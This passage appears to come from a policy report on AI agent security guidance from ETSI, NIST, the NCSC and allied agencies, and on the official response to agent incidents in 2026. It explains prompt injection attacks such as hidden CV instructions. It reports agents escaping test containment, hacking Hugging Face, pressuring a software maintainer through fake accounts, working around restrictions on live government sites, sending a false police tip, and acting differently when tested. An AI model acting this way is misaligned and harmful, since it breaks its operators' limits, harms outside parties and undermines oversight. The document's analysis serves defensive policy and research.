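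DSIT and the NCSC submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). After consulting the standards bodies of more than 30 countries, ETSI (2026) announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 14 January 2026. The standard still has 13 principles.

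The text went from British code to European Standard in less than a year, whereas NIST took 17 months to turn a draft of its OT guide into a final edition. ETSI probably moved quickly because it started from a text that many governments had already discussed. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI expects the standard to help companies meet the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, which would give it more weight than the British code has.

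### NIST's unfinished work

In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays that would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of controls, to AI systems, as it had already done for industrial equipment. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects.

NIST (2026) planned to reuse existing controls in its overlay for predictive AI, such as software that estimates when a machine will break down. It assumed that an organisation already applied the standard controls for a system of moderate importance. Its outline marked what the overlay would change in 11 example controls. NIST planned to rewrite the explanation of all 11 and recommend a setting for one, but not to change the wording of any requirement. For least privilege, the principle that users and programs get only the access they need, the new explanation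 covers AI models as well as people.

NIST put the agent volume last in the series. It planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In early December 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline but no draft overlay. The title had changed because a September executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term implies no particular level of ability.

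NIST also has a separate programme on agents. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, asked the public how to measure and improve agents' security, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

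Identity covers how a computer system recognises an agent and determines on whose behalf it is acting. NIST issued a concept paper on the subject, with comments due by 2 April according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Two blog posts followed, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agents and defines the terms.

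| Date | NIST's step |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Concept paper on overlays for AI |
| 8 January 2026 | Outline of the overlay for predictive AI |
| 17 February 2026 | Launch of the AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| 9 March 2026 | Deadline for replies on securing agents |
| 2 April 2026 | Deadline for comments on agent identity |
| 27 August and 27 October 2026 | Blog posts on agent identity |
| 9 November 2026 | Draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December |

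None of these projects had produced a final guide to securing agents by early December. NIST, NSA and CISA did complete a text on a narrower subject, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), after the agent incidents of summer 2026.

### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). On 8 December 2025 David C, an NCSC technical director, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison was dangerous and that security specialists who relied on it would choose the wrong defences.

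SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds each query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and any outside material as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so because nothing in its design marks the line as data. Developers can train the model to prioritise their own instructions, label the outside text or scan it for suspicious phrases.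 These measures make an attack harder, but an attacker can keep rewording the hidden line.

David C proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker doesn't have. Security specialists can usually repair such a program, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with fixed rules outside the model.

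One rule he recommends is that a model reading material from somebody should have only that person's permissions. Under this rule, an agent reading a hotel's web page could not reach the user's card number, because the hotel can't reach it either. The rule makes agents less useful, though, because an assistant would lose access to the user's files while reading email from strangers, and many people want an assistant that can use both.

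His argument leaves room for progress, because it concerns current language models and he wrote only that prompt injection "may never" be fully preventable. A program built around a model can also restore some of the missing separation. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, whom he cites, proposed a design in which one model plans the steps from the user's request alone and a second model, which has no access to tools, reads the outside material. A hidden instruction in that material can't add a step to the plan, but it can still make the second model report something false, such as the wrong price for a room.

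David C reasoned from how the models work rather than from any particular incident, much as the NCSC had reasoned from how people cope with passwords. He used the history of SQL injection as a warning. Attackers have used SQL injection since the 1990s. These attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after about a decade of breaches. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

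### Five groups of risk

The joint advice of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, came five months later. The Directorate wrote it with CISA, the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May and invited readers to comment through an anonymous survey. The advice is for organisations that build, sell or use agents based on language models. The agencies sorted the risks into five groups and illustrated each with a scenario.

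| Risk group | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its work requires | Attackers take over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then change contracts and approve payments through the agent |
| Design and configuration | Developers connect the agent to other systems insecurely | A customer support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up, so attackers who control a scheduling tool can reach billing and refunds |
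| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its owner did not intend | A malicious employee asks an agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, and then one of them picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened | Several agents jointly make an error in a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one caused it |

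In the first three scenarios, the damage depends on permissions that were too broad. The deleted logs are the clearest example, because the agent interpreted the request correctly. Checking whether the employee was allowed to delete logs would have prevented the deletion.

Some of the other risks in the behaviour group do not require an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running for as long as possible might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, or conceal security flaws they discover. Earlier security guidance dealt mainly with attackers, accidents and careless staff, but here the danger can come from the method a working program chooses for a legitimate task.

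All five scenarios in the advice are invented, and the agencies named no real incident. They could have used real cases, such as one in July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. An invented scenario can show how a failure might happen but not how often it does, so a reader of the advice can't tell which group of risks causes the most harm. CESG, by contrast, chose the five Cyber Essentials controls by looking at attacks that had succeeded.

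The agencies acknowledged that threat intelligence on agents was "still evolving", because existing threat lists focus on language models and industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms. They also described the relevant standards as immature. They still referred readers to OWASP's lists and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, to help them work out which attacks to expect.

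The agencies warned that a small change in wording can alter the result of an agent test, and that tests only partly reflect real use. They concluded that it was "nearly impossible" to confirm reliably that an agent is secure. This weakens their advice that organisations use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent can have more freedom.

### Old controls and new ones

The agencies made 108 recommendations for the four stages of an agent's life: 14 on design, 34 on development, 23 on deployment and 37 on operation. Another 14 cover research and cooperation on future risks. An appendix lists 18 security measures that an organisation should have in place before it uses agents.

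At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that systems can tell agents apart and block any they don't recognise. During development they should test the agent and vet the tools it will use. The agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and they want the descriptions written in a plain, standard form. An organisation deploying an agent should give it little access at first and add more in stages. Once the agent is running, the organisation should monitor it and require a person to approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

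Much of this advice would apply to any computer system. A simple way to separate the old advice from the new is to replace "agent" with "program" or "user account" and ask whether the recommendation would still be ordinary good practice. In a sample of every fourth recommendation, in the order the agencies printed them, 17 of the 27 are established practice by this test and ten are new with AI.

| Stage | Established practice | New with AI |
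|---|---|---|
| Design | Keep a register of trusted identities; use several layers of controls | Let people watch, interrupt and approve the agent's work as it goes |
| Development | Check inputs; attack the system to find loopholes; prevent data leaks; keep a list of software components; cut permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour | Train agents in simulated environments; sample many answers to find out what a model can do; use tools that interpret an agent's reasoning; avoid persuasive tool descriptions |
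| Deployment | Plan for incidents; train staff; block forbidden actions | Make the agent stop and ask a person when uncertain; have a second agent check new tasks |
| Operation | Use monitoring tools; keep full logs; store logs efficiently; require approval to delete logs; narrow permissions; demand fresh proof of identity for privileged actions; check authorisation at every request | Watch for drift from the agent's approved goal; check tools' replies for unsafe instructions; test whether the agent can get past its safeguards |
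| Total | 17 | 10 |

A few of these could be classified either way. Human approval could count as established because it resembles the old rule that two people must authorise a large payment, and staff training could count as new because its subject is AI. The sample is also small, so the share of established practice among all 108 could be anywhere from about half to four fifths. The classification is clearer in the appendix, where 17 of the 18 measures are established, including least privilege and credentials that expire when a job is done. The exception is advice to design systems so that people can detect signs of deception by an agent.

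The older measures have the advantage of long use, though some may not work as well on agents. A website can reject anything in a date field that isn't a date, but an agent has to handle free text, and no simple rule separates a harmless sentence from a hidden instruction. The agencies recommend prompt injection filters as one check on inputs, but accept that such checks only "partially mitigate" the risks. David C went further and told readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

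If David C is right, the recommendations that limit what an agent can do are worth more than those that try to keep hostile text away from it. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and a filter misses it. An agent that can only read invoices and draft payments for someone else to send can do little harm, but one that can send payments itself might lose the company's money. The agencies call strict adherence to least privilege "critical" but otherwise say little about which recommendations should come first. A small firm can't carry out 108 recommendations at once, and his reasoning would give it a sensible order.

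Human approval also limits what a successful attack can achieve, if the person checks each action carefully. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An employee asked to approve 300 actions a day will probably stop checking them closely, so an organisation may get more protection by requiring approval only for the few actions it can't undo.

### The rule on low-risk tasks

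The agencies' strictest advice appears in the introduction. Organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access. They should also consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. David C had similarly written in December that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

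The agencies did not define a low-risk task. They suggested classifying an agent's actions by likely impact, probability of failure and reversibility, but left each organisation to set the threshold. It is not always obvious which tasks are low-risk. Even an agent that schedules meetings can have excessive permissions, and the agencies gave the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.

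Other parts of the advice are hard to reconcile with the rule limiting agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies say that "high stakes" actions should need the agreement of several agents and a person, but an agent limited in this way would never take such an action. They also note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. They may have expected some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks and wanted them to do so with more protection.

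The rule may also be temporary. The agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access in stages. They call for caution until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but do not explain how to tell when this has happened. NIST's overlay for agents, due in 2027 at the earliest, might be one sign. Until the agencies set a test, a hospital that wants an agent to change patients' appointments has to judge for itself whether the task is low-risk and whether the rule still applies.

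## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the official response

The six agencies behind the May 2026 advice illustrated it with invented scenarios. Over the next five months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the British government's own AI testers reported real cases in which agents being tested reached other people's systems. The NCSC responded with interim advice on 20 August. NIST, NSA and CISA followed with ten voluntary practices on 16 October.

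### Agents that reached real systems

In the first case, models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber security tests, according to the company's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full risk, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

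An opinion piece on CyberScoop, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), dates this case to July and credits it with setting off the summer's other disclosures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had noticed or made public. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the other cases. NPR reported on 8 August that Meta's AI had breached an outside firm during security testing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer.

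In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Fake accounts had put similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils before the 2024 back door. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted.

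The institute also replayed the scenario and found that the model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but this may be partly because they suspected a test, since they also said more often that they were being tested.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

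*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of these cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

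| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and August | A Claude model files 20 visa applications |
| July | OpenAI's models compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| July | Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project during the UK institute's test |
| July | A Claude model sends the false tip to the police |
| 8 August | NPR reports the Meta case |
| 20 August | The NCSC publishes interim advice |
| Late September | Anthropic detects the false tip |
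| Early October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its cases |
| October | The UK institute publishes its investigation |
| 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish ten practices |

The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A legal duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, like the one CISA has proposed for infrastructure companies, would have brought the warning forward by days, whereas better monitoring could have done so by weeks.

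Existing reporting laws also contributed little. California requires AI developers to report some serious incidents, but GovAI notes that state officials judged the Hugging Face case to be below the threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and GovAI argues that they left important questions unanswered.

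### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published its August advice as a blog post. It said it wrote the post because AI systems had recently carried out "unsanctioned or unintended activity" in several incidents (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). This documents a link between the advice and a class of incidents, though the quoted explanation doesn't single out any company's case.

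OpenAI's case became public in July at the earliest. Because it prompted the other disclosures, it was probably public by 8 August, when the Meta case was in the news. The NCSC therefore took between 12 and 50 days to respond.

The NCSC told organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy an agent needs. Heaton, who runs a small advisory firm, summarises the NCSC's three levels of autonomy as a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The levels range from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act entirely alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the controls around it should be.

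According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the organisation should then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services. The NCSC warned against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, because an agent or an attacker may get round them. Higher-risk agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires. Network connections should be off by default, and the organisation should allow only those the agent needs.

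The NCSC warned that isolation may also fail, because an agent could discover mistakes or flaws in the controls around it. It therefore advised organisations to separate, where possible, the agent's own activity, the supporting systems and the service that runs the model. It also advised them to work out each agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could reach with its passwords, keys and open login sessions. A named person should be responsible for the agent, and the organisation must be able to stop it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

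These recommendations fit poorly with the May advice, in which the NCSC and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Less than four months later, the NCSC explained how to protect higher-risk agents. A firm that already runs such an agent needs the August advice, but a firm still deciding whether to build one could reasonably ask which advice to follow.

The NCSC said that formal guidance was in development and would replace the post. It does not appear to have published that guidance by early December, more than 15 weeks later. Organisations are still working from interim advice, which the NCSC said should evolve with the technology.

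### Ten practices for organisations that test agents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, by NIST, NSA and CISA, has a narrower audience. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The agencies published it between 69 and 107 days after OpenAI's case became public, and seven days after Anthropic's disclosure.

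| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

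Several of the technical controls are familiar, such as least privilege and a short list of permitted network connections, all routed through a monitored gateway. Others apply only to AI. The agencies want organisations to limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents can't coordinate without permission. The agencies pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored. Organisations should design their controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" mistakes and flaws.

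Another practice is to give agents instructions that state the limits of the task. The UK institute's replays suggest that this will not be enough alone, since the model attacked no less often when it was told that the target was an outsider. The replays don't show that such instructions are useless, because telling a model about the target is not quite the same as forbidding it to attack. But the results are a reason to treat instructions as a supplement to controls outside the model.

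The agencies also want both people and AI to test the controls, but human oversight is hard to provide at this scale. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because of the volume of data.

The agencies defined two new terms. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Such actions count as an incident even if they affect nobody outside the organisation. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

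The agencies distinguished control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cyber security incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both a control incident and a cyber security incident.

| Event | Under the October definitions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models compromise Hugging Face | Control incident that also caused a cyber security incident |
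| A model files visa forms on a live government site | Control incident, in Hoefer's view, without any hacking |
| A hidden instruction on a hotel's web page makes an agent send out a card number | Cyber security incident, because an attacker directed the agent |
| A tester finds that an isolated system had an open internet connection, which no agent used | Control near miss |

The last two rows are invented. The hotel case shows that classification can be slow, because it depends on whether an agent acted alone or followed a hidden instruction, and a company may need weeks to find out. A company that waits for the answer before notifying anyone would lose the benefit of reporting early.

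When the NSA announced the practices on 20 October, it described control incidents more narrowly than the joint definition, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). If an agent escaped from its sandbox and touched nothing else, that would count as a control incident under the joint definition but perhaps not under the NSA's. The NSA also urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, although the agencies wrote them mainly for a much smaller audience.

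For the reporting stage, the agencies set up channels for companies to share information on incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. According to Hoefer, the agencies also called for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root cause analysis and an after-action report. Companies should create their own channels for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. The Philadelphia police could have used one to ask about a strange tip, if they had known it came from an AI company.

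Recording near misses would be an advance for computer security. Hoefer argues that many reports together could show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm.

The agencies deferred some necessary work, listing incident severity scores and the use of AI to test the defences of critical systems under "Areas for Future Work". Until the agencies publish common scores, each company has to write its own. Two companies could rate the same escape differently, and NIST would struggle to compare their reports.

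### What the two texts add to the May advice

Both texts repeat much of the May advice, including least privilege, monitoring and human oversight. The table lists the main points where they go further.

| Addition | Where | Documented link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of three levels of autonomy before choosing controls | August | Yes, for the advice as a whole |
| Do not rely on the model's own safeguards | August | Yes, for the advice as a whole |
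| Keep the agent, its supporting systems and the model service apart | August | Yes, for the advice as a whole |
| Be able to cut an agent off from its model at once | August | Yes, for the advice as a whole |
| Plan for agents that find flaws in their own controls | August and October | Yes in August; not stated in October |
| Block routes for copying the model or running it unwatched | October | Not stated |
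| Definitions of control incident and near miss | October | Not stated |
| Check containment before restarting agents | October | Not stated |
| Notify affected parties, the government and the public | October | Not stated |

The NCSC linked its advice to recent incidents but did not match any measure to a particular case. The American agencies were less explicit. In their introduction, they described incidents that "might occur" in training and testing, then wrote that "these incidents" show the importance of traditional security. The wording suggests that they had the summer's cases in mind, but they did not name any in the introduction, and the NSA attributed the release to the technology's growing use.

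NIST was also working on the subject before the summer. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin published on 2 November, describes a workshop on 14 May that drew more than 400 people. A federal directive had prompted that work, which already covered harm from an AI system's unintended actions. NIST might therefore have published something similar without the incidents, though probably not so soon or with so much about escapes from tests. Its next steps include updating SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cyber incidents, which the October practices draw on.

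Some additions fit the reported cases closely. OpenAI ran its tests with the models' safeguards reduced, so containment depended entirely on controls outside the models. The advice on copying a model matches none of these cases. The agencies seem to have included it because of what agents might do next, much as CESG warned of stolen cloud passwords in 2014, ten years before the Snowflake thefts.

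### Advice on attackers who use agents

A company's own agents may misbehave, and criminals or spies may use agents to attack it. The August and October texts deal with the first problem, and the authorities have published separate warnings and advice on the second.

In September 2026, the NSA published its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene*, which advises defenders to list the equipment on their networks, use multi-factor authentication and install security fixes, then move on to more demanding measures. The NSA says it checked these measures against attack plans written by AI and software flaws found by AI. Nearly all the recommendations are old, because attackers who use AI mostly exploit the same weaknesses faster and at more organisations. The guide has a documented link to the NSA's experience of responding to incidents in general.

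In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit, and called for urgent investment. On 3 December, Eddy's *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026) reported that CISA had since published defensive guidance for government agencies and infrastructure operators.

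Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder that no criminal had sent. In its first hours, such an intrusion may look to the victim just like an attack by criminals using agents. CISA's advice on containing agents quickly could help in either case.

Agents may also be easier than people to catch with canary tokens, which are fake files or passwords that raise an alarm when touched. A careful human attacker might avoid them, but an agent issuing thousands of commands could trigger one within an hour. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, recommends using these tokens, and the defenders in the incident it analysed said they should have had them in place.

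### Voluntary practices and exposed victims

Critics' main objection is that the practices are voluntary. Two days before the agencies published them, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In its policy paper, OpenAI also wants governments to require developers, and the companies that host and use AI, to secure the systems they control.

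The White House has used stronger language than its agencies. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. On 15 October it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. The next day the agencies listed "Notify Government" among voluntary practices for companies.

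There is a good argument for keeping the technical practices voluntary for now, because the agencies expect new solutions to keep changing the details. An order written too early could force companies to use the wrong controls, as TSA's July 2021 order to pipeline companies did for some operators. The argument is much weaker for reporting, because telling the government and the victim about an escape doesn't depend on which sandbox a company uses. TSA's earlier order on reporting also needed far less rewriting.

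A second complaint concerns victims. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave them dangerously exposed. The agencies do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to accept reports from outsiders, but both measures depend on the developer noticing the incident and choosing to follow voluntary advice.

The SANS Institute has offered companies a list of nine questions based on failures in the incident it analysed. One asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request from the supplier and what the company owes its own customers. Another asks whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only that it had found no sign of tampering. The difference would matter a great deal to a company like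 Hugging Face, whose customers download the files it stores.

SANS also asks what a company would do if its AI provider refused to analyse material from the attack. The company could keep a downloadable model ready on its own computers, but it should first check that model for hidden behaviour. SANS reports that the affected team had not done this check.

The agencies recommend that companies work with external auditors and evaluators, but some critics think that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cyber security firms. Those firms have more experience of tracing intruders through a network, while the smaller groups know more about why a model behaves as it does. Investigating an escaped agent requires both kinds of knowledge, so the companies could reasonably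 hire both.

The request for candid reports also carries a legal risk. Hoefer points out that a thorough account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawyers already advise victims of ordinary breaches against writing such accounts. Developers have even more reason for caution, because in a control incident the company writing the report may also have caused the damage. Voluntary guidance can't keep a report from being used in court, so companies may follow the containment practices but include little detail in their root-cause analysis.

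Even full compliance by the large developers would leave out much AI agent activity. Matias and Zhang point to the many agents that people download and run themselves, about half of which are designed to work in unconstrained environments. They also cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, no AI company would be monitoring the model behind it, and there might be no operator willing to report the incident.

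## How quickly and how well AI agent guidance can mature

The NCSC and the American agencies published responses to the agent incidents of summer 2026 within weeks or months, much faster than NIST has ever revised its OT guide. But guidance is mature only when the agencies issuing it know which measures work, have dropped those that don't, and can check whether an organisation follows the rest.

### The measured times side by side

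The response lag for agents can be measured from 21 July 2026, when the hack by OpenAI's models became public. An account of an AI bill on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, refers to "Tuesday's revelation" of the hack, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on the same bill on Thursday 23 July.

| Measure | Cyber Essentials | SP 800-82 | Pipeline directives | AI agent guidance |
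|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response lag | About 9 months, for the Microsoft Exchange attacks | No documented response; 11 months to almost 8 years until an edition described an attack | 18 days | 30 days for the NCSC, 87 for the American agencies |
| Revision interval | 12 to 24 months since 2022 | 23 months to more than 8 years | Usually about a year | No text revised so far |
| Draft to final | No public draft | Under 13 months, then 17, for the last two editions | No public draft of the orders; permanent rule unfinished after 19 months | No public draft has become final |
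| Final text to enforcement | 8 weeks to 7 months | A year for federal agencies; none for most private firms | Days, for the first order | None, because every text is voluntary |

How quickly guidance is published seems to depend more on its form than on its subject. NIST helped publish ten short practices on agents 87 days after the OpenAI case, but took 17 months to finalize the draft of its 316-page OT guide. TSA and the NCSC each responded to an incident within about a month by issuing short texts without public consultation.

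Earlier research also helped. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the centre had been studying agents for some time and drew its interim advice from that work. The 30 days are therefore the time the NCSC took to publish advice it had largely worked out before the incident.

The table can't show which guidance is better, because guidance written quickly isn't always good. TSA wrote its July 2021 order quickly and had to rewrite it within a year. Each response lag comes from one incident or a handful, and the SP 800-82 figures are based only on when the guide first mentioned an attack. The gaps in the last column mostly reflect age, because the joint advice on agents was only seven months old in early December.

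The response lag also excludes any time before the public learns of an incident. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives an Australian example. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of the country's social services agency in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. OpenAI confirmed the breach on 23 September, so an authority that responded within a day of the confirmation would still have acted about three months after the breach.

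As a rough forecast based on the last two editions of its OT guide, NIST would not publish the final text of its planned control overlay for agents until 2028, even if it released a draft in January 2027.

### Ordinary causes and replayed incidents

People who expect agent guidance to mature quickly can argue that much of it already exists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners wrote in May that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. They advised organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. NIST, NSA and CISA's October text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), takes the same approach. Eight of the ten technical controls in its first practice cite a numbered element of NIST's general Cybersecurity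 Framework.

Research on real failures gives this argument some support. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that they could verify and in which the agent's own choice had caused the harm. Of these, 72 had harmed someone in real use, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and being able to take drastic actions without a check.

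One of the 62 was an email assistant whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails. IT departments have long guarded against this kind of accident by requiring confirmation before a mass deletion.

Researchers can also replay agent incidents, which is rarely possible with a breach that depended on human decisions. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline in two versions that differed only in the cause given in the original report. In one of these incidents, Replit's coding agent had deleted a customer's live database. In the first version, the project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records, while in the second, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the runs of the first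 version and in none of the 15 runs of the second.

The team made 108 of these replications, at a cost of $3.28 each. AI agents did most of the building, and ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of runs without the blamed cause.

The paper reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five models caused it in only 57 during the main runs. Another 23 needed older or weaker models, and 16 needed changes such as allowing more time or adding a missing detail of the original product.

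The same method can test controls. The five models caused no harm in the replications that required a user to confirm actions. The six agencies recommended human approval in May, and researchers tested a form of it within about six months. In contrast, the first test of forced password changes came 25 years after the advice and had no comparison group.

The test conditions favoured human approval more than an office would, because a simulated user approved only what the task required and never tired of checking. Another defence, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, cut the harm caused by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2%, but only someone who already knows about a hazard can write such a warning.

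### Flaws without a fix and models that keep changing

The main reason to expect slow progress is that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, as David C of the NCSC argues. Guidance on prompt injection therefore has to start without a dependable fix like the one programmers had for SQL injection.

The six agencies gave two further reasons, warning that rules designed for people do not always work for agents and that an agent may act differently each time it receives the same prompt. Wang and colleagues found an example of the first problem when they recreated part of the OpenAI incident.

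During OpenAI's tests, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the recreation, 70 agents worked in separate containers, and 35 lacked a key they needed to finish their task. Of those 35, 11 posted requests for the key on a shared message board listed in their configuration. None of the 70 agents posted when the configuration listed a read-only service instead.

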